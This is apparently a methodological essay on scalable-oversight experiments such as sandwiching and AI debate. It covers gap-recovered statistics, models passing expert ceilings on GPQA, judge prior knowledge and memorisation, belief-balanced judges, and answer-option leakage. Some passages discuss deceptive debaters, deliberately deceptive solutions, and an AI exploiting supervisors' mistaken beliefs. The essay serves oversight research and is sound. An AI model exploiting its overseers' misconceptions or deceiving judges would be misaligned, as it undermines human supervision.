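The two tasks look similar on this measure, but majority votes are arguably the fairer comparison because both ceilings are for groups of people. Majority votes recovered 50% of the gap on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY. MMLU's ceiling is also a guess. Individuals recovered 65% of the gap if experts would score 85%, and 48% if experts would score 95%.

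Khan and colleagues' human judges were 60% accurate unaided and 88% accurate after debates. The share of the gap that debate recovered depends on the ceiling used: 97% with the borrowed ceiling of 89%, 85% with the converted ceiling of 93%, and 70% with a ceiling of 100%.

The measure comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues and writes it in terms of excess risk, meaning a model's error above the lowest achievable level:

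(excess risk of weak teacher − excess risk of student) / (excess risk of weak teacher − excess risk of ceiling model)

If the error is the share of wrong answers, the lowest achievable error cancels out and the calculation is the same as for a judge. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, the value usually lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) shows how widely the share of the gap recovered can vary when the gap is small. In one set of experiments with the DeepSeek-MATH model, the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, a gap of only 8.2 points. Each point of accuracy therefore changed the share recovered by about 12 percentage points. Twenty variants of the paper's training method scored between 12.0% and 21.8%, which means they recovered between 7% and 127% of the gap. All the accuracies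 are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, or 22 percentage points of the share recovered, before counting any error in the weak model's score or the ceiling.

The general reason is that the gap is in the denominator. Write *R* for the share recovered, *G* for the gap, and s_a, s_u and s_c for the standard errors of the assisted, unaided and ceiling scores. If the three measurements are independent, the standard error of *R* is approximately

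(1/G) × √(s_a² + (1 − R)² s_u² + R² s_c²)

The next table assumes that each score has a standard error of 3 points and that the help recovered half the gap.

| Gap between judge and ceiling | 95% margin on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| 40 points | ± 18 points |
| 20 points | ± 36 points |
| 10 points | ± 72 points |
| 5 points | ± 144 points |

With a gap of 10 points, the researchers cannot rule out that the help did nothing or that it lifted the judge past the experts. In the last row, even the margin is unreliable, because the errors are large enough that the true gap could be zero or negative. The share recovered would then be undefined or have the wrong sign.

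Bowman and colleagues' gaps were wide enough to avoid the worst of this problem. If four people's answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, and the ceilings are exact, the 95% intervals for the ratio are roughly 37% to 74% on MMLU and 50% to 76% on QuALITY. The difference between the two estimates, 55% and 63%, is therefore well within the noise. Readers can check this only if the paper reports the three raw accuracies along with the ratio.

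### How the order changed on GPQA

GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues released in 2023, looked like an excellent task for sandwiching. It consists of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, people with PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes per question. After correction for guessing, the experts' 65% is equivalent to knowing 53% of the answers, and the non-experts' 34% to knowing 12%. The non-experts were restricted by their lack of expertise, and searching the web did little to make up for it.

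GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, which placed it between the non-experts and the experts, but barely ahead of the non-experts. A stronger model would have made a better experiment, and such models existed for a short time. GPT-4o, for example, scored 50.6% on the Diamond subset, the 198 high-quality questions that most later work uses.

The figure for GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which also announced o1, the model that ended this period less than a year after GPQA's release. OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and reported that o1, at 77.3%, was the first model to beat them. The experts scored just under 70%, according to press coverage reprinted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

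Whether o1 outperformed the experts depends on which experts it is compared with. LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks and so a weak source, lists the original validators' accuracy on the Diamond subset as 81.3%, which o1 did not reach. But Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because the expert validators had answered them correctly, which inflates the validators' score. OpenAI's recruits had no part in the selection, so their lower score is the fairer expert ceiling. This is another reason to test experts on the final questions after filtering is finished.

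The choice of ceiling soon stopped mattering. UK Government BEIS's December 2025 evaluation report, *GPQA*, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 92.9% on the Diamond subset. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

The December 2025 report also shows how easily a test can underestimate a model. It lists GPT-5.1 at 65.2%, although o1 had scored 12 points higher more than a year earlier. The GPT-5.1 run took about two minutes and the Gemini run about 70, so the low score probably reflects settings that gave GPT-5.1 little time to reason. Because the report lists experts at 69.7%, a researcher who relied on the GPT-5.1 run would have concluded that GPQA still worked for sandwiching with a new OpenAI model. If debaters in the main experiment then get more time to reason, they will be stronger than the model that passed the check.

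MMLU has become unsuitable for the same reason. OpenAI reported 92.3% for o1-preview in September 2024, above the hypothesised 90% for a committee of experts. Anyone who repeated Bowman and colleagues' experiment with that model would have found a very wide gap between the participants and the model, but none between the model and experts.

### Where experts still led

Some researchers have looked for tasks on which experts still outperform models. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Some solutions are correct, and others contain errors that experts have located or described. The researchers asked models to say whether a solution (or, in some datasets, a single sentence of one) was flawed and, if so, to identify the error.

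Lojban was the only one of these datasets on which every model performed well below human experts in the March 2025 version of the paper. The main Lojban reviewer had worked with the language since 2009 and had chaired the committee that defines it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models for the version published at the AAAI conference, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, matched the Lojban expert. The o3 release they tested dates from 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the first version of the paper.

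The table shows the 2026 results for identifying errors.

| Material | Best model | Expert baseline | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| Arguments about Python code | 76.8% | 59.6% | Programmers |
| US law | 81.9% | 58.7% | One lawyer |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% | One Lojban expert |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% | Vote of three clinicians |
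| GPQA Diamond questions | 69.1% | 78.5% | o3 with the correct solution |
| University mathematics and science | 87.4% | 90.5% | o3 with the correct solution |

Experts lead by a small margin in surgery, but their score is based on only 39 flawed sentences, with a 95% interval of 74% to 95%. In the last two rows, the "expert" is a model. Recchia and colleagues had no human baseline for these datasets, so they gave the model both the correct and the flawed solution and checked whether it named the same first error as the human authors. This ceiling changes with the model. In the 2025 version, which used an older model as the expert, it was 73.8% for GPQA and 92.6% for mathematics and science.

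The model outscored the experts by a wide margin on the medical questions, but the expert baseline is weak. The researchers picked four fifths of the questions because a version of GPT-4 had got them wrong. Most of the clinicians practised in Britain, and the exam was American. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, with internet access, and agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. An answer counted as correct only if it described the same problem another clinician had named, so the 34.4% partly measures disagreement between doctors. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians together might have done better, so a model that beats this baseline may still fall short of the best available human performance.

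### After the model passes the expert

When a model overtakes the experts, researchers lose the expert as a reference point, but the restricted judge can still rank below the model. For example, a non-expert who scores 34% on GPQA is further behind GPT-6 Astra than behind any earlier model.

Performance gap recovered is one measure that becomes misleading when the model outperforms the expert. A judge who accepts every answer from a model with 96.3% accuracy recovers (96.3 − 34) / (65 − 34), or about 200% of the original gap, without supervising anything. The judge with help should then be compared with a judge who simply trusts the model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues for more rigorous baselines in this situation, where judges see output from a system that they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Bowman and colleagues' participants met this harder standard,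 beating the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks.

GPT-6 Astra would be much harder to beat because it leaves few errors to catch. Its score of 96.3% on 198 questions means about seven wrong answers. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that around 8% of GPQA questions may be invalid, so several of those seven could be faults in the answer key. The remaining errors are too few to measure how well judges detect them.

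Recchia and colleagues suggest going back to weaker models, since a dataset that the best models have mastered can still test whether a method helps a weak judge evaluate a model of middling ability. On several of their tasks, Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, another model scored clearly higher, and either the experts or the best model scored higher still, so the three could serve as judge, evaluated model and expert. This restores the ordering easily, but the researchers note that methods that succeed on tasks the best models have not mastered may be more likely to generalise to future systems.

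Another solution is to introduce errors deliberately. In debate, one advocate always argues for a wrong answer, however often the model would be right if asked directly. For GPQA, Recchia and colleagues had experts, most of them with PhDs, produce a correct and a deceptive solution to each of 191 Diamond questions. The experts started from drafts by GPT-4 and tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. Half of the solutions are wrong by design, and the relevant gap is in the ability to judge solutions rather than answer questions. However, errors produced on request may differ from those a deceptive model would make.

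Researchers can also move to harder questions, but eventually no single expert can answer them either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this case. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a complicated patient but still be certain that the heart is not the cause. Such a judgment rules out only one option, but researchers can estimate a model's accuracy by combining many such judgments.

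In the simplest case, each question has *k* options, and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is *a*, it chooses the excluded option with probability

q = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

so its accuracy is

a = 1 − (k − 1)q

If a model picks the excluded option on 5% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 85%. With 400 questions, the standard error is about 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 with an ordinary answer key, so the method needs more than three times as many questions for the same precision. The assumption about which options experts rule out matters more than this loss of precision. If experts mostly exclude answers that no competent model would choose, *q* will be too low and the model will look more accurate than it is.

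## Whether the judge already knows the answer

Prior knowledge is the simplest form of leakage. People pick up facts from the news, school and work, and their general sense of what is plausible can be enough to choose between two statements about a subject they have never studied. A model's training data cover a large part of the public internet, so they may include material on the subject, the hidden text or even the published answers to the test.

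### Stories a model may have seen in training

Human judges are fairly unlikely to already know the answers to questions about fiction. General knowledge doesn't reveal what happened to an invented character, and few people have read any given one of the little-known science-fiction stories in QuALITY. Judges may still guess well from how such stories usually go, which could partly explain why Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% without help.

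Most models that have served as judges, however, have probably seen Project Gutenberg's stories in training, because the texts are free online. This is an inference, since developers rarely say exactly what they trained on.

The usual check is a question-only test, like the one Khan and colleagues gave their naive judges. A score clearly above chance is a sign of leakage, either from memory or from clues in the options. The test works well if the model has memorised the dataset itself, because the question alone is then enough for it to recall the answer. Khan and colleagues' model judges scored 48%, which is no sign of leakage, though 47 questions are too few to rule it out.

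A model may also remember a story but be unable to use the memory until something prompts it. A word-for-word quotation from the story is a much better prompt than a short question, and the judges in the debates saw such quotations. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did better when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, probably because a dishonest debater finds it harder to mislead with quotations alone. But the quotations could also have helped the judge recall the rest of the passage, and a question-only baseline can't rule that out. One way to check would be to give the unaided judge the question with an irrelevant quotation from the same story. If accuracy rises, the judge is remembering something, since the quotation contains no evidence about the answer.

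Researchers can also test memory of the text directly. *Speak, Memory* (2023) uses a "name cloze", in which a model must fill in the one name removed from a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains no other names. The name should be nearly impossible to guess without knowledge of the book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) estimates how much of a given book a model with publicly downloadable parameters has memorised. Neither approach replaces the question-only test, because a model can learn a plot from summaries without memorising any sentence of the story, and it can recite a passage without working out what the passage implies about a question. Newly written stories would avoid most of these problems until they too end up in training data.

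### The same questions with people and models

Carro and colleagues used real facts instead of fiction, so they depended on judges knowing little about the subject. Their ten topics were developments they thought few people would know well, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements. For example, one general pair is about whether anyone has achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Earth. In one of the specific pairs, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one is that it never sustained a fusion reaction.

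The true statements came from specialised sources such as NASA, and the false ones were written with similar length and detail. No outside expert checked the statements. Some of the topics are also less obscure than others. For example, anyone who remembers Concorde knows that supersonic passenger aircraft existed.

The study covers 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Before any help, people averaged 48.49% accuracy, and models with no instructions about what to believe averaged 79.58%. The table lists the models separately and uses the guessing correction to convert accuracy into a share of known answers.

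| Judge | Accuracy before any help | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 86% |

On the same 100 questions, the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, could score far higher than a person, but even a perfect score would put it only 7 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. Carro and colleagues used leaderboards to show that the debater was stronger, but leaderboard rankings don't measure this gap, because a model can be much weaker in general and still know these particular facts. Even Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, did far better than the average person.

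Carro and colleagues say much the same about their results. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models scored high from the start and had little left to learn. Khan and colleagues' model judges couldn't have known the events of a hidden story from their training data, and they gained much more from debate.

### How an average near 50% can hide strong beliefs

To get model judges with lower starting accuracy, Carro and colleagues told them what to believe. In the simplest version, a system prompt gave the model either the true or the false general belief about the topic. With three small models, they also tried adding a persona and altering the models' internal activations. Accuracy before the debate averaged 51.95% across the methods, which looks like guessing.

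Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 52.27% across the two conditions, but it was not guessing. It was right 91.41% of the time when told to hold the true belief and 13.13% of the time when told to hold the false one. The other four large models showed the same split. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 96.97% with the true belief and 3.54% with the false one.

The human judges' accuracy also depended on which general belief they held, though less strongly. In the main debate experiment, they averaged 41.3%. The 47 people who held the true general belief were right 61.7% of the time, and the 45 who held the false one were right 20% of the time. A difference this large would be extremely unlikely if everyone had been guessing (p < 0.001). Across all five human experiments, there are reported results for 493 people, slightly fewer than the 507 decisions the paper counts. Among these 493 people, 65% of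 those with the true belief chose the right specific statement, compared with 30% of those with the false belief.

A judge who scores 13% on two-option questions can tell the two statements apart very well but has the wrong idea about which is true. Reversing all of that judge's answers would make 87% of them correct, so the judge isn't ignorant in any ordinary sense.

The average can't show any of this. If a share *w* of the judges hold the true belief and are right with probability *g*, while the rest are right with probability *e*, then

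average accuracy = w·g + (1 − w)·e

With two equal groups, the average is 50% whenever the false belief hurts as much as the true one helps, whether the groups score 55% and 45% or 100% and 0%. The models' 51.95% therefore mostly reflects the decision to give half of them the wrong belief, though Carro and colleagues cite it as a sign that their dataset is challenging. The 48.49% for people is better evidence of difficulty, since their beliefs were already fairly evenly divided before the researchers randomly dropped some responses to balance the groups.

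### Why being wrong is different from not knowing

A debate can help an uninformed judge just by adding information, but if the judge is confident and wrong, that information has to outweigh what the judge already believes.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the difference if we assume that a debate triples the odds a judge gives the right answer. An uninformed judge starts at 1 to 1, ends at 3 to 1 and picks the right answer with 75% confidence. A judge who is 85% sure of the wrong answer starts at 15 to 85 and ends at 45 to 85, or about 35% confidence in the right answer, and so still picks the wrong one. A judge who was already 85% sure of the right answer becomes more confident but gives the same answer.

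This debate would therefore raise accuracy from 50% to 100% in a group of uninformed judges, but accuracy would stay at 50% in a group where half the judges are confidently right and half confidently wrong. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the debate had failed in the second group, although it gave both groups the same evidence. Real debates are less reliable and real judges aren't perfect Bayesians, but this is a serious problem for anyone who substitutes a balanced group for an ignorant one.

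Carro and colleagues' figures for changed answers suggest that the problem is real for some models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the true general belief, it started with 17 wrong answers and corrected 12 of them after the debate. When it was given the false belief, it started with 172 wrong answers, corrected only 13, and abandoned 23 of its 26 right answers. Debate mostly brought its answers into line with the belief in the prompt. Other models were easier to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.54% to 20.20%.

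People behaved very differently. Those with the false belief corrected 13 of their 36 errors (36%), and those with the true belief corrected 6 of 18 (33%). The group with the false belief gained more accuracy (24 points against 9), but mainly because it had more errors to correct. The counts are small, but there is no sign that the false general belief made people harder to persuade.

The models may not have been wrong in the same sense as the people. The system prompt told them to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but to change position if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might treat these instructions as conflicting. A model that keeps giving the wrong answer may only be playing its assigned role, and may still have the knowledge that gave it 85% accuracy without the prompt. It would then be a poor stand-in for a supervisor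 who is honestly mistaken, and an even worse one for a supervisor who doesn't know the answer.

### Plots and statistics that show the difference

The next table compares three hypothetical groups of judges answering two-option questions. In the first, everyone guesses. In the second, half the judges have a true general belief and half have a false one. In the third, all the judges know the facts behind half the questions and share a misconception about the others. The guessers give themselves a 50% probability of being right, and everyone else says 90%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this probability and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

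| Group | Average accuracy | Accuracy by belief | Accuracy by question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% and 50% | about 50% on each | 0.25 |
| Judges have opposite beliefs | 50% | 90% and 10% | about 50% on each | 0.41 |
| Judges share misconceptions | 50% | 50% and 50% | 90% on half, 10% on half | 0.41 |

Plotting accuracy for each question would expose the shared misconceptions but not the opposite beliefs, because the two kinds of judge have scores that cancel out on every question. Splitting the judges by belief would reveal the opposite beliefs but miss the shared misconceptions. Experimenters need to do both, and to ask about the general belief before the specific question so that they can form the groups without looking at the scores.

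The spread in scores between questions needs to be compared with the spread expected from chance. If 20 people guess on each question, luck alone will give the question scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. In the third group, the standard deviation would be about 41 points. The comparison would be much less useful with only two or three answers per question, because luck alone would then produce a much wider spread.

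Stated confidence can reveal both problems, provided that judges report it honestly and the scale has a clear meaning. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was about 85% when its average accuracy was 52%, so its stated confidence plainly didn't show that it lacked the answer. The mismatch came from the false belief, with which its confidence was 83% and its accuracy 13%. With the true belief, it was quite well calibrated, with 87% confidence and 91% accuracy.

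The human ratings are harder to interpret. In the main debate experiment, people with the true belief gave an average confidence of 55 and people with the false belief gave 61, so the group that was usually wrong was, if anything, slightly more confident. But Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). Someone who is guessing could reasonably answer 0, even though they have a 50% chance of being right. For a calibration plot, it is better to ask for the probability that the chosen answer is correct, from 50% to 100%.

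Another useful plot shows accuracy after removing all answers below a confidence threshold. As the threshold rises, accuracy should rise for judges with partial knowledge but may stay the same or fall for judges who are confidently wrong. Khan and colleagues made this plot for answers given after a debate. In their plot, 65% of answers had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. The same plot for answers given before any help would test the restriction.

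The rising curve can be summarised by a single number, usually called the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not indicate accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of model judges, the values after the debate were 0.83 to 0.89 for judges assigned the true belief and 0.10 to 0.37 for those assigned the false one. Judges with the false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Confidence followed the assigned belief, and combining the groups would have hidden much of this.

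### The case for starting with half the judges wrong

Carro and colleagues deliberately balanced the judges' beliefs so that some started out right and others wrong. This lets the experiment measure how often debate corrects a mistaken belief and how often it leads a judge to abandon a correct one. Both matter because the main argument for debate is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Keeping a similar balance across experiments also makes methods easier to compare. And real supervisors have mistaken beliefs, which an AI system might learn to exploit, so a method that works only on people with no opinion would have limited use.

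These are good reasons for studying mistaken judges, but using such judges changes what the result means. After the debate, people in the main experiment were right 57.6% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%, which isn't significantly better than chance. The improvement is significant because they started at 41.3%, and judges who start below chance could improve just by losing confidence and guessing. The individual changes make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Only 4 people went from right to wrong, while 19 went from wrong to right. If everyone had switched to guessing, about half of the 38 people who started with the right answer would have ended up wrong. Debate does seem to have corrected real mistakes. A group with weak or no beliefs would be a better test of whether debate can take uninformed people well above 50%.

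*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used a topic on which people have much stronger opinions. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose as judges 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed some of 121 factual claims as true or false.

The sceptics started only slightly behind. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, where beliefs were supposed to be weaker, the corresponding difference was about 35 points. The likely reason is that Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to follow from the false general belief, while many of the COVID-19 claims have no such connection. For example, someone who distrusts all masks might readily accept the true claim that homemade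 cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. A judge with strong opinions on a topic therefore won't necessarily have strong or mistaken beliefs about the particular questions in a test.

A starting accuracy of about 63% is equivalent to knowing roughly a quarter of the answers, so these judges were neither ignorant nor evenly divided between truth and error. Their confidence points the same way. The paper gives final accuracy at three levels of initial confidence, along with the share of right answers that judges abandoned (*h*) and the share of wrong answers that they corrected (*b*). Starting accuracy is then

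(final accuracy − b) / (1 − h − b)

For the debates, this comes to about 57% at low confidence, 56% at moderate confidence and 70% at high confidence. Highly confident judges were right more often, as you would expect if they had some real knowledge, but those near 100% must often have been overconfident.

The researchers also collected 184 claims about climate change, but only model judges assessed them. The models' training data almost certainly contain a great deal about climate change, so the judges may already know many of the answers. In addition, 146 of the claims are true, so a judge that answered "true" every time would score about 79%.

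In the human COVID-19 results, judges who were wrong before a debate corrected themselves less often when they were more confident. Of those with low confidence, 61.5% switched to the right answer, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. The groups were probably small, and confident judges may have faced different claims, but the trend is what the Bayesian argument predicts. It means that two experiments with the same unaided baseline could measure quite different gains from the same debates if their judges differed in confidence.

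## Clues in the questions and answer options

A judge who knows nothing about a subject can still beat chance if the wording of the test hints at the right answer. Suppose a question about a hidden story asks why the pilot turned back, and the two options are "He was afraid" and "He realised that the beacon was probably a decoy". Most people would pick the second option without reading the story. It contains extra detail and a "probably" because the question writer had to make the correct option accurate, a constraint that didn't apply to the wrong one.

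Other clues are just as easy to leave in. A distractor may be too silly to be true or not fit the question grammatically. One option may differ in kind from the rest. Another question about the same story, such as "How did the crew find out that the beacon was a decoy?", may give away the answer to this one.

Exam writers have rules against most of these faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) took 19 such rules from education research and used a language model to check 12 benchmarks against them. The model flagged every item in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short description, for breaking at least two rules. But its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, and a broken rule doesn't show that anyone can exploit it. An experimenter still needs to know how many answers the judges can get from the wording.

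### Hiding part of the item

The usual way to check for such clues is to hide part of each item and count how many answers a solver still gets right. Language researchers call this a partial-input baseline. It became well known through work on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither.

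Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets, one for each possible label. One premise described a woman and two men on a loading dock. For the hypothesis that had to follow from it, one worker wrote that at least three people were there. For the neutral hypothesis, the worker wrote that the woman was working to provide for her family. Workers could easily write something true by giving a vague count, or something the premise left open by inventing a motive. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, and not the premise. It did far better than always guessing the most common label.

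Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. Kaushik and Lipton applied the idea to reading comprehension, also in 2018, with models that saw the passage but not the question. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also succeed when a language model wrote it, and that a classifier trained on one model's sentences works well on another's.

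For multiple-choice questions, the corresponding test shows the options and hides the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer position. The highest score was on HellaSwag, the only one of the three benchmarks where people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the distractors, so the solver may have been able to tell correct answers from distractors by style. Experimenters run the same risk if they take true statements from human sources and ask a model to invent the false ones.

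In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items. The table compares some of their results with those of models without this training. The GPT-5 result, on the school science test ARC, comes from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025). The last column corrects for guessing.

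| Benchmark | Solver | Chance level | Options-only accuracy | Share solved beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 70B, untrained | 25% | 58.5% | 45% |
| ARC | GPT-5, untrained | 25% | 55.7% | 41% |
| MMLU | Qwen3-4B, trained | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Qwen3-4B, trained | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. This lowered the chance level but made the correct option easier to recognise. The same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the training, so a low options-only score may just mean that the solver hasn't yet learned what to look for.

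### A clean test for one judge and not for another

Answer options can contain clues even when their lengths are matched. In a single-author company preprint, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Always picking the longest option scores only 27.8%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% from the options alone. In one question, a wrong option states that a child may carry out "various" everyday transactions, where the law uses the word "minor". Someone who knows the law's wording could reject that option without seeing the question.

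Ovcharov then tried to remove the leaking items. He gave Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and dropped the items it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, on the 8,128 items that remained. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screening, still got 51.5% right without the question.

An options-only test therefore shows only whether the kind of solver that took it can find the answers from the options alone. This limitation is less serious for an oversight experiment than for a public benchmark, because the experimenters know who their judges will be and can test similar ones. They will get misleading results if they screen the items with a cheap model and then recruit people, or if they reuse an old set of questions with a stronger judge.

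Answer habits can also look like clues. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the remaining items, apparently above chance, but it had answered A 92% of the time and A was correct for 29% of the items. To separate habit from content, Ovcharov took 400 items and put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. Let q_A be the share of the time that a model picks position A, and so on. If the model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct option at A is simply q_A, and its average accuracy over the four positions is

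(q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D) / 4 = 1/4

however lopsided the habit. Any excess over 25% must come from the content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 12% right with the correct option first and 65% with it last. Its average was 36%, so it had a strong habit and was also using real clues.

### What an options-only score proves

If a solver scores above chance when it sees only the options, and a preference for certain answer positions doesn't explain the score, then the options contain information about the answer that the solver can use. The solver may not rely on that information when it can also see the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested for this reliance by ranking models on ordinary items and again on a set that would penalise any model that ignored the question. No model dropped far enough in the ranking to suggest that it relied on the options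 much more than the others did.

A solver that sees only the options may also infer the question from them instead of relying on a superficial clue. In an example from *BenchMarker*, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A solver might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly.

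Models seem to reconstruct questions in this way. When Llama 2 guessed a question from the options in ARC and then chose the right answer, its question matched the meaning of the original in 42% of 43 cases. The stronger models that Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied matched the original more often. When these models tried to infer the question, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where they chose the right answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how they chose.

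Both routes count as leakage in an oversight experiment, because the judge gets the answer without the help under study, but they need different remedies. Rewording can remove a superficial clue. Balepur and colleagues describe an item that asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Rewording will do much less against a judge who reconstructs the question and answers it from knowledge, because that judge knows the subject.

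If the questions are about an invented story, a judge that sees only the answer options gains little by working out the question, because the answer is only in the story. A high options-only score is then a fairly clear sign that the wording of the options gives away the answer, unless the judge is a model that has memorised the story.

### Two options, four options or none

When Michael and colleagues cut QuALITY's four options to the correct one and the best distractor, they changed the available clues as well as the chance level. Suppose a judge can dismiss two silly distractors on every question but has no idea which of the other two options is right. With four options, this judge scores 50%, which, after correction for guessing, is equivalent to knowing a third of the answers. With only the two plausible options, the judge still scores 50%, which is now chance. The cut also prevents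 judges from looking for the odd one out, which takes at least three options.

Cutting a question to two options keeps any differences between the correct option and the closest wrong one, and the judge can now compare the two directly. These differences can be large, as TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, shows. After two researchers found that picking the odd one out of its four options scored well, its developers released a version with only two. Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached its 83% on that two-option version.

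Some formats only move the clues to where the options-only test can't detect them. In the legal benchmark LEXam, the question lists several statements and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". Ovcharov found that options-only accuracy was at chance, as it had to be if the combinations contain no clues by themselves. But the statements in the question may contain many clues, and a real judge will read them.

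Free-text answers remove option clues, but then someone has to decide whether each answer is right. Chandak and colleagues gave a model the correct answer and asked whether the free-text answer matched it. On difficult mathematics problems, even a very small grading model agreed with a rule-based check at 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Results from a multiple-choice version of the problems agreed with the check at only 0.26, mostly because the tested model could pick correct answers that it couldn't produce. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 as a grader when it had the correct answer, but 0.72 without it.

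Debate experiments are hard to run without answer options, because debaters need fixed answers to defend. Researchers can still ask unaided judges to write an answer before they see the options. A judge who writes the correct answer probably knows it, while one who can only pick it from a list may be using clues. The score on these written answers can't replace the unaided baseline, though, because its chance level is close to zero and the judges in the main experiment see the options.

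### Clues from timing, repeated stories and style

The procedure can reveal the answer even if the options are perfectly worded. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches. If each speech had appeared as soon as it was finished, a judge could have learned to side with the faster debater, so they withheld both speeches from the judge until both debaters had submitted them.

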